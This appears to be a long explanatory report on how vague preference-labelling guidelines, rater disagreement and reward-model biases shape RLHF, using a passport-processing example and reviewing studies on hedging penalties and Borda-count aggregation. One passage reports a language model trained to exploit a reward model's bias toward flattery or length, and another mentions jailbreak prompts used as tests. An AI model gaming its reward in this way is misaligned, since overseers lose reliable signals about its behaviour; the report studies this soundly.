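In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that the designers of every labelling project should choose between two purposes. In a prescriptive project, they discourage personal opinion and ask raters to apply one belief spelled out in the guideline. A social media company needs such labels to train a filter that enforces its own rules. In a descriptive project, the designers encourage personal opinion because they want to learn how beliefs vary.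 Neither purpose is better in general, but if the designers never choose, the labels will neither represent a range of beliefs nor reflect one consistently.

Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.20. The second group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines, and their kappa was 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and their kappa was 0.15, no better than the first group's.

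That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle what "helpful" means with a one-line definition. But the experiment was about hate speech and tested only one set of detailed guidelines, so it doesn't show how much detail is enough. No amount of detail will cover every case. Röttger and colleagues point out that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that raters have to fill any gap with their own judgement.

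In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) extended this framework to alignment, or steering language models towards intended behaviour. They added a separate choice of whether to name the qualities raters should judge. Under a broad guideline, raters judge only which response is better, while under a specific one they judge named qualities such as honesty. Either kind can be prescriptive or descriptive. When OpenAI's researchers collected judgements of summaries, they asked broadly which summary was best but described a good summary in detail. In Anthropic's 2022 project, researchers named specific qualities and let raters decide what those qualities meant.

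Anthropic deliberately left the meaning of helpfulness to its raters. Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method rather than define the term, so they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make the data as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked set. Their raters agreed with the company's own researchers only about 63% of the time. Like Anthropic's question, the instruction "Choose the more helpful response" leaves raters to decide what "helpful" means, although it looks more precise than "Choose the better response" because it names a quality.

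Coyne asks why a developer should defer to raters' choices at all, and finds three possible roles for them:

- Extension: raters stand in for the developer and choose as the developer would. A suitable question is "Which best fits company policy?"
- Evidence: raters help the developer find something out. This may be a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or it may be what the public thinks.
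- Authority: raters are a representative group with some right to decide how the model behaves. A suitable question is "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?"

The same disagreement means something different under each role. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the passport question, and 70 choose "Six weeks" while 30 choose the clarifying question.

| Role of the raters | What the 70–30 split means |
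|---|---|
| Extension | One side is wrong, and the developer knows which. If the developer would have asked the question, 70 labels are errors. |
| Evidence about a fact (which response gets users to the right figure?) | One side is wrong, but the developer doesn't know which. The majority is a clue, and people who know about passports are a better one. |
| Evidence about public preference | Nobody is wrong. About 30% of people like to be asked first, and that percentage is the finding. |
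| Authority | Nobody is wrong. The group has decided by vote, and the developer has a reason to accept the result. |

These differences affect how a developer should check the work. Under extension, it makes sense to test raters against the developer's own answers and drop those who often differ. If the raters are there to represent the public, that test removes people whose views the developer wanted to collect. Similarly, a majority label is adequate when dissent is error, but it discards the result when the developer wanted to measure the split.

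Coyne places InstructGPT under extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' labels, aiming for about 75%. He places Anthropic's project under evidence because Bai and colleagues selected raters for the quality of their conversations rather than for agreement.

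The instructions rarely make the rater's role clear. OpenAI asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could take this as a request for company policy, for community standards or for a personal view. He calls the resulting mixture fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why raters in this field so often disagree, though he offers no measurements. All 19 OpenAI raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Their confidence, like that of survey respondents in general, is weak evidence that they all read the instructions the same way.

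The 2026 guideline for research reports was meant to show how raters trade off the four criteria, yet a rater had to match at least 80% of the authors' own choices on 20 practice pairs before starting work. The authors say they meant this to align raters' understanding of the criteria without imposing a single correct taste. But the practice answers recorded which report was better overall, so someone who understood all four criteria perfectly but cared more about completeness could have failed.

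### What the user needs

OpenAI's raters mostly judged prompts that customers had written. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who sees only the prompt may misjudge what the customer wanted. They asked raters to infer the intention as best they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Raters marked about 8% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as ambiguous. Skipping the least clear prompts is a reasonable way to avoid guesswork, but it also removes some for which a clarifying question would be the best response.

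For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. Lenzner and Menold also advise against hypothetical questions like this one, because people have to imagine a situation and hold it in mind while they judge. One rater might imagine planning a trip next year, and another flying next week.

Bai and colleagues avoided most of this by having raters write their own prompts and continue the conversation with the response they preferred. Meta's raters also wrote their own prompts. These raters knew what they had meant, although someone who makes up a passport question for a labelling task doesn't need the answer for a real trip. Mercor's sample describes this arrangement too, along with another in which the customer supplies the prompts. If a developer copied the definition of helpfulness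 from the first arrangement to the second, it would refer to "your task" even though the rater had no task of their own.

Harm also depends on the user's situation. OpenAI at first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the output. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones that raters could answer from the text, such as whether it contained violent content.

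Raters may not use the context they are given. In *PADMÉ*, they could open the policy that the AI agent had to follow, but it was closed by default and the instructions said they wouldn't need it for most pairs. The experiments on survey definitions suggest that few people would open it.

### Ties and scale points

Meta's raters for Llama 2 had to choose a winner and then rate how much better it was on a four-point scale, whose lowest point was "negligibly better / unsure". A rater might choose that point because the responses seem almost equal under a guideline they understand, or because they see a large difference but don't know which response the guideline favours. On held-out helpfulness labels, the helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time for pairs marked "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time for pairs at the lowest point, where guessing would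 give 50%. The researchers attribute the decline to the subtlety of the differences and the subjectivity of the raters. Uncertainty about the guideline could also contribute, but it's impossible to tell because both situations share a label.

Meta later changed the lowest point on the scale to "marginally better" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), which left unsure raters without an option that described their situation. The researchers trained only on pairs rated at the top two points.

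*PADMÉ* instead asked raters how confident they were and defined every point on the scale, as a guess, leaning one way, or certain. This is clearer, but it doesn't measure how much better a response is, since a rater can be certain that one response is very slightly better.

Developers who allow ties often discard them. OpenAI encouraged raters to declare a tie when two outputs seemed similar in quality, then left the ties out of training. Anthropic told raters to choose a button near the middle if the responses were equally good, and especially if both had serious problems, then excluded the weakest preferences from its data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean up preference data, reports that many pairs gave extremely ambiguous signals. The team discarded any pair where a rater couldn't decide which response was better.

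The 2026 guideline for research reports bans ties because pilot studies found that allowing them made the borderline pairs the noisiest part of the data. Raters must now choose, and each pair gets the majority label from at least three ratings. This produces a label for nearly every pair, but a rater who can't tell how the guideline applies has to guess, and the guess looks like any other label. Discarding undecided pairs instead keeps those guesses out of the training data, but unless someone reads the pairs first, the developer loses evidence of where the guideline was unclear.

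### Hedges, clarifying questions and refusals

When a request lacks information, a model can ask for it, give a tentative answer, refuse, or offer something more limited. Razeghi argues that these are different ways of applying a principle such as helpfulness, not just differences in style. None of these four responses appear in Mercor's sample.

Other guidelines do, and they favour different responses. OpenAI counted asking for clarification as helpful if an instruction was "too confusing". The passport question is incomplete rather than confusing, so raters could disagree about whether the rule applies. The prompt in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* defines a helpful response as one that directly addresses the question, which seems to favour "Six weeks".

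Hedging gets less attention. OpenAI's instructions include one case, in which a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should correct the false premise and not reply "It's not totally clear". The guideline for research reports lists "hedging without substance" as a fault, which implies that some hedging has substance, but raters have to decide for themselves which hedging that is.

Anthropic gives the most explicit guidance, although its policy is to let raters interpret the words for themselves. Bai and colleagues reprint parts of a longer set of instructions with worked examples. In one, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. Giving an exact price is a "terrible response", because the model had no access to prices and did not know the date. Admitting this and refusing to help is good, but it is better to admit it, suggest a search engine and add that tickets probably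 cost a few hundred dollars. In another example, a user wants to introduce a new dog to a cat, and the model asks for a description of the pets. This counts against the response, because the model doesn't need a description to start helping and should ask only for relevant information.

For the passport question, these examples clearly favour the hedged answer over "Six weeks". They also make the clarifying question a reasonable response, since the country and type of application are relevant, but they don't establish whether raters should prefer it to the hedged answer.

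Kirk and colleagues classify Anthropic's project as one that gave raters no definitions, which fits its stated policy better than it fits these examples. But raters saw the examples only if they followed a link, while the basic instructions appeared automatically. Raters who followed the link were in effect working under different guidelines from those who didn't.

### Checking the passport guideline

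The one-line guideline "Choose the more helpful response" leaves something open on every count:

1. Undefined words: does "helpful" mean quick to use, informative, or likely to lead to the right figure? The three raters in the passport example each chose a different one of these.
2. Priority: the line names only one criterion, so there seems to be nothing to rank. But a developer who defines "helpful" as accurate, complete and brief will need to say which comes first, because the hedged answer is more complete and "Six weeks" is briefer.
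3. Whose judgement: should raters choose what they would like, what most users would like, or what the company wants its model to do?
4. The user's situation: is this someone idly curious or someone about to book a flight? May the rater assume a country?
5. Ties: what should a rater do who thinks that "Six weeks" and "Usually four to six weeks" are both guesses? With only two buttons, that rater has to prefer one guess.
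6. Special cases: may a clarifying question win against an answer? Does a hedge count as useful information or as a failure to commit?

Some of these questions affect more labels than others. Suppose the developer adds a rule that a response should ask first whenever the correct answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. If all three raters follow it, the clarifying question wins both of its comparisons unanimously, instead of losing each by two votes to one. The rule doesn't settle the choice between "Six weeks" and the hedged answer, because neither asks anything.

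## When different readings add noise and when they add bias

The three passport raters disagree, but that alone doesn't show that the guideline did any damage. Random slips also make raters disagree, and a reward model can learn the right order from data with many such slips. Careful raters who share a misreading are more dangerous because they can make a reward model score the wrong answer higher, even when they are a minority.

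### One pair, two kinds of error

Suppose a guideline is meant to favour answers a user can safely act on, and raters choose between Response A ("Six weeks.") and the hedged Response B ("Usually four to six weeks ..."). Let d be the log-odds that a rater who reads the guideline as intended chooses B, so that a share σ(d) of these raters choose B. If d is 1, 73% of them choose B.

Now let each label flip with probability e, through a slip of the mouse or a lapse of attention. A label favours B if the rater prefers B and the label stays put, or if the rater prefers A and the label flips:

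P(label favours B) = (1 − e)σ(d) + e(1 − σ(d)) = (1 − 2e)σ(d) + e

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the flips do:

P − ½ = (1 − 2e)(σ(d) − ½)

As long as e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so the flips shrink B's lead but can't reverse it. If 20% of labels flip, 64% still favour B, and the gap between the fitted rewards falls from 1 to 0.57. More labels won't restore the original gap, but they will make the order of the two responses more certain.

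Misreadings work differently. Let no label flip, but let a share q of the raters take "more helpful" to mean "gives one usable answer". These raters favour A by log-odds of 2, so only 12% of them choose B. Writing d1 for the intended reading (1) and d2 for the other (−2), the overall share is

P(label favours B) = (1 − q)σ(d1) + qσ(d2)

This formula does not guarantee that the order stays the same. If 40% of raters hold the second reading, 48.6% of labels favour B, and the fitted reward for hedging becomes slightly negative.

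| Labels on the pair | Share favouring B | Fitted reward gap in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone holds the intended reading | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| Same, with 20% of labels flipped at random | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| Same, with 40% of labels flipped at random | 54.6% | 0.19 |
| 20% of raters hold the second reading | 60.9% | 0.44 |
| 40% of raters hold the second reading | 48.6% | −0.05 |

The order reverses when q reaches (σ(d1) − ½) / (σ(d1) − σ(d2)), which is 0.231 divided by 0.612, or about 38%. The threshold is below half because the second group agrees more, splitting 88 to 12 while the first splits 73 to 27. This difference is plausible because raters who ask "Which gives one usable answer?" can easily pick out a direct response, whereas judging what a user can safely act on takes more thought.

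A rater who clicks at random flips half of their labels, so a developer would get a 20% flip rate if 40% of the raters didn't read the responses. On this pair, those raters would do less harm than the same number of conscientious raters who misunderstood "helpful".

Some consistent errors behave like noise, such as a rater's tendency to favour whichever response appears on the left. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that label flips in one direction have the same effect on the training objective as symmetric flips at the average rate, provided that each position on the screen is equally likely to hold the preferred response. Shuffling the positions meets this condition. Shuffling does not remove the effect of the second reading, because raters who follow it will choose the direct answer on whichever side it appears.

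### More labels and majority votes

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions fail, training still finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the observed choice probabilities. If 48.6% of labels favour B, a larger data set brings the model's predicted probability of choosing B closer to 48.6%.

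With 101 labels from the mixed group of raters, the majority wrongly favours A about 61% of the time. This rises to 81% with 1,001 labels and 99.7% with 10,001, so a developer who pays for a hundred times as many labels gets the wrong answer almost every time. If 20% of labels are instead flipped at random, the majority favours B 99.8% of the time with only 101 labels.

Majority votes have the same limitation, because they increase the share of whichever side is already ahead. If each label favours B with probability p, the majority of three independent raters favours B with probability p²(3 − 2p). Voting therefore raises B's share from 64% to 70% with random flips, but lowers it from 48.6% to 47.9% with the two readings.

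Training a language model against the reward magnifies even a small reward gap, such as −0.05. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of producing B rather than A by e^(gap/λ), where e is about 2.718 and λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the gap left by random flips multiplies the odds of hedging by about 300. The gap left by the two readings multiplies them by 0.58, so the model hedges less than it did before training, even though 60% of the raters read the guideline correctly.

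### Hidden context and the Borda count

When a reward model ranks many possible responses, mixed readings can cause reversals that no single pair would reveal. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse this in *Distributional Preference Learning* as an effect of hidden context, which means anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's income or mood can be hidden context. They also mention raters who interpret the labelling instructions differently and so judge by different, unrecorded objectives.

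They prove that standard preference learning combines such raters by Borda count, a rule named after a voting method. A response's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the other responses. If the data is unlimited and raters compare every pair equally often, the learned rewards rank the responses by Borda count, because training adjusts each score until the response's predicted win rate matches its actual one.

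To see how this can go wrong, add a Response D to the passport question: "Ten weeks." This time, let every rater choose consistently:

- 60% hold the intended reading and rank B above A above D, because ten weeks is further from the truth than six.
- 40% want one usable answer and rank A above D above B, because they prefer any single figure to a range.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to D | Borda count |
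|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Six weeks." | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B: hedged answer | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| D: "Ten weeks." | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

B beats each of the other responses by 60 to 40, yet A gets the highest reward. The fitted scores predict that raters will choose A over B 58% of the time, but only 40% do. With only A and B in the data, more than half of these raters would have to follow the second reading to reverse the order. Adding D, which nobody ranks first, lowers that threshold to a third.

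The result therefore depends on which other responses the developer happened to include. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO also follows the Borda count, so skipping the separate reward model does not remove this dependence. For 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, they estimated how strongly each political group favoured each answer option, then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions.

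Shirali and colleagues also give an example in which a third of the raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary wins, though no group strongly prefers it. A guideline could favour medium-length answers in the same way if some raters think it rewards thoroughness and others think it rewards brevity.

Hidden context isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches the order of average utility (how good each response is on average across the hidden contexts) if the variation around that average is independent and has the same distribution for every response. This condition generalizes the noise case. Different readings of the guidelines break it because they raise or lower the utility of particular kinds of response.

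Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's 2022 data as a test because its raters had judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and a third on both sets together, without marking which task each label came from. They then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The combined model had learned a compromise that neither group of raters had been asked for. It scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 52% for the helpfulness model and 4% for the harmlessness model.

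### Why a thousand raters can count as fourteen

The design effect is survey statisticians' standard correction for people who resemble one another. If raters come in teams of n, and the choices of two people on the same team have correlation ρ (rho), the effective number of independent judgements is the number of raters divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this to raters who work under the same stressful conditions. With teams of 200 and a correlation of only 0.1, they calculate that 1,000 raters supply about as much information as 48 independent ones. They assumed that correlation because nobody has measured it among preference raters.

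A shared reading could make ρ much higher. Suppose there are five teams of 200 raters, and each team learns one of the two readings from its own trainer. With a 40% chance of the second reading, the variance between teams on the passport pair is 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.731 − 0.119)², or 0.09. The total variance of the choices is 0.25, so ρ is 0.36. The design effect is then about 73, and the 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 14 independent raters.

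Correlation between raters doesn't itself favour either response because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, it doesn't change the average shift in the labels. But it does make the result depend more on luck. B wins with 61% of the labels if one of the five teams happens to have the second reading, but A wins if two do. A developer who calculates the margin of error assuming 1,000 independent raters will be far too confident in either result.

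### Can better training fix it?

When label errors are random, a developer can largely correct for them in training without changing the guideline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) made half of the training labels arbitrary and still obtained reward models that scored 0.757 and 0.629 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.532 and 0.452 when all the labels were random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random choices under the Bradley–Terry model changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The predicted relationship between scale and performance still held, although the theory requires more comparisons when labels are noisy.

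If the flip rate is known, a developer can also undo its effect on the reward gap. Solving the first formula for the original share gives

σ(d) = (P − e) / (1 − 2e)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version of DPO that builds this correction into training. For a flip rate e, it multiplies the loss for the recorded label by (1 − e), subtracts e times the loss for the reversed label, and divides the result by (1 − 2e). When the flip rate is one half, the divisor is zero and the correction is undefined, because such labels contain no information.

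If 20% of labels are flipped at random, the correction turns the observed 64% back into 73%. But if a developer mistook the two readings for 20% random flips, the correction would turn 48.6% into 47.7%. For any flip rate below one half, the corrected share stays on the same side of 50% as the observed share, so the correction cannot repair a reversed order.

More flexible methods let the error rate vary from one response to the next. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that these rates generally can't be determined from the noisy labels alone, so they also use a small set of labels known to be correct. In existing data sets, they kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest. Their models scored single responses rather than pairs. The table shows R², the share of variation in the clean test labels that the scores explained. A negative R² means the model did worse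 than always predicting the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Best of 12 methods without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM, with 5% clean labels | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

These are real gains, but the researchers created the errors themselves and knew the correct labels. For practical use, Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels from expert audits or by having several people judge the same item. Using several judges would fail for the passport pair, since repeated judgements from the same raters converge on the majority's answer. An expert audit would work only if the experts knew which reading the guideline's authors intended.

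In an example from Pan and colleagues, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. They describe both as appropriate, but treat the practical one as the true preference and a vote for empathy as a possible error. A developer building a companion for lonely people might instead treat empathy as the true preference, and the votes for it would then be the correct labels.

Another approach is to use rater-specific models, the simplest of which adjust only for how each person uses the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a slope and an intercept for each of 1,394 raters, pulling the estimates towards the group average where a rater had supplied little data. This reduced the error in predicting people's scores by 8.58%. Accuracy in predicting which of two responses a person preferred stayed at 0.6834, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the order of the responses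 on it. The method therefore helps with raters who are generous or severe, but not with raters who interpret "helpful" differently.

Training a separate reward model for each rater can capture different standards. *TIGER* (2026) did this with ratings of research ideas by two doctoral researchers and three language models. For all five raters, the model trained on a rater's own scores predicted that rater's choices best, beating models trained on another rater's scores by up to nine percentage points. For the passport question, such models might show that some raters reward hedging and others penalise it, but the developer would still have to decide whose model to use.

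Averaging the models still requires this decision. Shirali and colleagues treat the average reward across groups as the natural target when people have different preferences, and prove that nobody can learn it from anonymous comparisons. Their remedy needs a label from every group on every pair, and uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree. But an average makes sense when all the groups have a legitimate claim, not when one of them has misunderstood the question. In the passport example, the average gap is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2), or −0.2, so a method that learned the average perfectly would favour "Six weeks" more strongly than ordinary training does.

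### What the labels can't show

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, examine what anonymous choices between two options can reveal. An even split could come from people who all waver, from two equal groups with firm and opposite preferences, or from people who have no preference but must choose anyway. All three produce the same data. Letting raters abstain reveals the third case, and asking the same raters twice separates the first two. On the passport pair with 40% misreading, two different raters would disagree 50% of the time, but one rater asked twice would give different answers 32% of the time. If the flips were purely random, the two figures would be equal.

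Repeated questions can therefore reveal a stable division between raters, but not its cause. Saravanan and colleagues say that the division may reflect lasting differences in values or "hidden task interpretations", and that their method doesn't distinguish between the two.

In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reach a stronger conclusion by making a stronger assumption, that the raters form exactly two groups, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. If there are at least five responses and we know exactly how often each one beats each of the others, we can almost always recover both groups' preferences, even from anonymous comparisons. Real data sets rarely come close to meeting these conditions, since many contain only two responses to each prompt. Even when the preferences can be recovered, the comparisons don't show which group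 is which.

This last limitation would remain even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. Suppose two companies use the same one-line guideline, but one means the first reading and the other means the second. If they use the same raters, 60% of whom hold the first reading and 40% the second, their data sets will be identical. Any method that uses only the labels must then give both companies the same reward model, which will be wrong for at least one of them. A method that always sided with the majority would be right for the first company only because most raters happened to share that company's reading.

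The missing information has to come from outside the labels. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of giving it to a reward model. They used GPT-4 Turbo to create more than 20,000 paired examples in which the better response depends on a stated criterion, such as whether an essay on pineapple pizza uses nutritional facts or considers the economics of the food industry. Without the criterion, an existing reward model agreed with the correct labels 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Adding the criterion to its input raised agreement to 87%, and a version trained on such examples reached 98.5%. Reward models can therefore follow different standards when each example includes the one that applies. Ordinary preference data lacks this information because nobody asked the raters what they took "helpful"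 to mean.

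## What reward models learn about hedging and clarifying questions

Reward models often give hedged answers lower scores, even when the answers are correct. They also seem to be bad at evaluating clarifying questions. Both tendencies would lower the scores of the more careful responses to the passport question, the hedged one and the one that asks for the country. The guidelines may be partly responsible, since most barely cover hedges or questions. But the same scores could come from raters who dislike doubt under any instructions, from raters who can't tell which answer is true, or from a reward model that exaggerates a slight pattern in its labels.

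### How an admission of doubt lowers the score

The most recent direct test comes from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They examined five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a leading benchmark. Using questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, they wrote each answer in two forms: "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." A sensible reward model would rank the possible responses in this order:

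1. correct and direct
2. correct with a hedge
3. wrong with a hedge
4. wrong and direct

All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Their accuracy, meaning how often they scored the correct answer above a wrong one, also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge.

The researchers removed much of this penalty without retraining the models. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, h, from which it computes the score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gave them a direction p that stands for hedging. They then subtracted the part of each response that lay along this direction:

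h′ = h − (p·h)p

After the correction, each model gave higher scores to direct answers on questions where it had originally ranked the answers correctly, and to hedged answers where it had ranked them wrongly. The models therefore held some information internally about how doubtful an answer was, but the penalty on hedging had masked it.

Three of the five models came from the same training project, so the five are not independent cases. The hedge was also a bare admission of doubt. An answer such as "Usually four to six weeks, longer in summer; check the current estimate" tells the user much more, and a reward model that penalises "I'm not entirely sure" might still reward the range and the advice. The researchers worked only with finished reward models, so they could not trace the penalty to the labels or the raters' instructions.

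Earlier studies had found similar penalties. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to responses from a standard test set. When they compared two copies of the same response, one with a score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad. Language models trained with preference labels also stated higher confidence in their own answers than earlier versions of the same models.

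*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined both a reward model and the labels used to train it. The model, which Fein and colleagues tested again in 2026, was a small one from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Zhou and colleagues gave it answers about capital cities that expressed different degrees of certainty. Plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott") 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86.

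The labels showed a much weaker pattern. In the four data sets used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters were mildly biased against expressions of uncertainty and did not favor emphatic certainty.

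### Vague answers can win

A reward model can penalise hedges without rewarding precision. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that four reward models chose a vague answer over a specific one about 61% of the time. More than half of the models' choices conflicted with the human majority.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to be broader and shallower, then rewrite the result to be specific again. Both versions were therefore rewrites, and they were roughly equal in length. The questions were mostly about language-processing research and needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers supplied the human judgements themselves. Those judgements are therefore well informed but not independent.

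Vagueness in this study means making many general claims with little detail, which is different from hedging. A vague answer to the passport question might read, "Processing times reflect a range of factors, including the type of application, seasonal demand and location." The hedged answer includes a figure and an indication of how far to trust it, while the vague one includes neither.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Together, they suggest that a language model trained against such rewards could learn to avoid errors by saying less, without saying that it is unsure. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may go unpenalized in training data because they are hard to prove wrong. If so, a guideline to mark down errors but not empty answers would make the problem worse. The researchers did not test this, and all four reward models were trained on the same preference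 dataset.

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which training a language model to exploit a reward model's bias toward either flattery or length also made the other problem worse. A developer who reduces the penalty on hedging should therefore also check how the change affects vague answers.

### Four explanations for the penalty on hedging

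The experiments above show that the penalty exists, but not what caused it. There are four main possible causes, and more than one may contribute. Each implies that a different change would reduce the penalty.

| Explanation | What should reduce the penalty |
|---|---|
| The guideline was silent about hedging | Give the same kind of raters the same pairs, with a rule about hedges |
| Raters like confidence | Little, unless the rule overrides their taste |
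| Raters could not check the facts | Show them the correct answer |
| The reward model over-generalised | Train it on pairs that differ only in the hedge |

**Over-generalisation** has the clearest support. In the data that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters rejected only 53% of the texts containing hedges. Yet the reward model scored plain statements 5.89 points above hedged ones, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means raters would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the labels covered long texts on many subjects while the test used short answers in which the hedge was a large part of the wording. Even so, the raters' mild bias cannot by itself explain so large a gap.

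Reward models can also disagree with the labels they were trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model of the same design, trained on the same four data sets. On 26% of the pairs in Anthropic's data, it gave the higher score to the response that the rater had rejected. On 8% of the pairs, an earlier version of the model had agreed with the rater, and training on these labels reversed its choice. Some of the labels may have been wrong, since a separate language model also disagreed with the raters on many of the pairs where the reward model did. These figures cover all kinds of responses, but they show why a reward model's scores are an unreliable guide to what raters chose.

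The experiment with confidence scores supports the same conclusion. Leng and colleagues note that preference data generally contain no responses with a stated score, so raters could not have misread a guideline on "Confidence: 9". The reward model must have generalised from other responses. A little extra training to favour high scores on chosen responses and low scores on rejected ones largely corrected the problem. The reward model then favoured low confidence on rejected responses, and its choices between ordinary responses hardly changed.

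Bharadwaj and colleagues use technical jargon to show how a weak pattern in labels can become a strong one in a reward model. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none, perhaps because jargon was more common in good answers. When the researchers changed only the jargon in an answer, people chose the version with more jargon about 21% of the time, but the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. Reward models could similarly learn to penalize hedging more than people do, if the models writing the responses tend to hedge when they are about to give a poor answer.

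The best experimental evidence about people supports the explanation that **raters could not check the facts**. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write responses in a cautious tone, an assertive tone or their normal one. Paid raters marked factual errors, and the authors carefully checked about 300 of the responses. The table leaves out responses that refused the request.

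| Tone of the response | Contained factual errors, according to raters | Contained factual errors, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters found the most errors in the cautious responses and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of the actual order. The cautious responses were often shorter, so they had less room for mistakes. Each percentage is based on only a few dozen responses, but the raters clearly relied on tone.

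This happened even though the guideline clearly told raters to check facts using Wikipedia or Google, which they apparently did not do well enough. A developer who sees raters preferring assertive errors should therefore ask whether they have the time and knowledge to check answers before rewriting the definition of accuracy.

The claim that **raters like confidence** is harder to establish. In the same study, responses that people rated as more assertive also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68 out of a possible 1. Hosking and colleagues point out that they can't tell which caused which, since good responses may sound more assertive. In the label counts from Zhou and colleagues, emphatic answers did slightly worse than plain ones, which seems to contradict a preference for confidence.

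The conflict is smaller than it looks, because people take plain statements to be confident. Zhou and colleagues ran a trivia game in which 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it about 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic or plain, but looked the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. Raters who choose a plain statement over a hedged one may therefore be choosing confidence, even though they dislike boasting.

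People can also learn to value hedges. In another version of the game, the system hedged only when it was wrong, and players found out after every round whether they had been right to rely on it. They made the right decision 97% of the time. Raters rarely find out whether a hedge would have prevented a mistake.

A lack of guidance on hedging remains a plausible explanation for the penalty, but it has the least direct evidence. None of these studies gave raters different instructions about hedging for the same responses, so they can't show how much of the penalty a clearer guideline would remove.

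Hosking and colleagues came closest to varying the instructions. One group of raters judged overall quality by whatever criteria they thought important. Another first checked each response for a list of errors, including factual ones, and then judged its quality. The second group's quality scores were more closely related to the errors. Telling raters what to check can therefore change what they count as good. But the list did not include hedging, and the researchers did not report whether cautious answers scored higher when raters checked for errors first.

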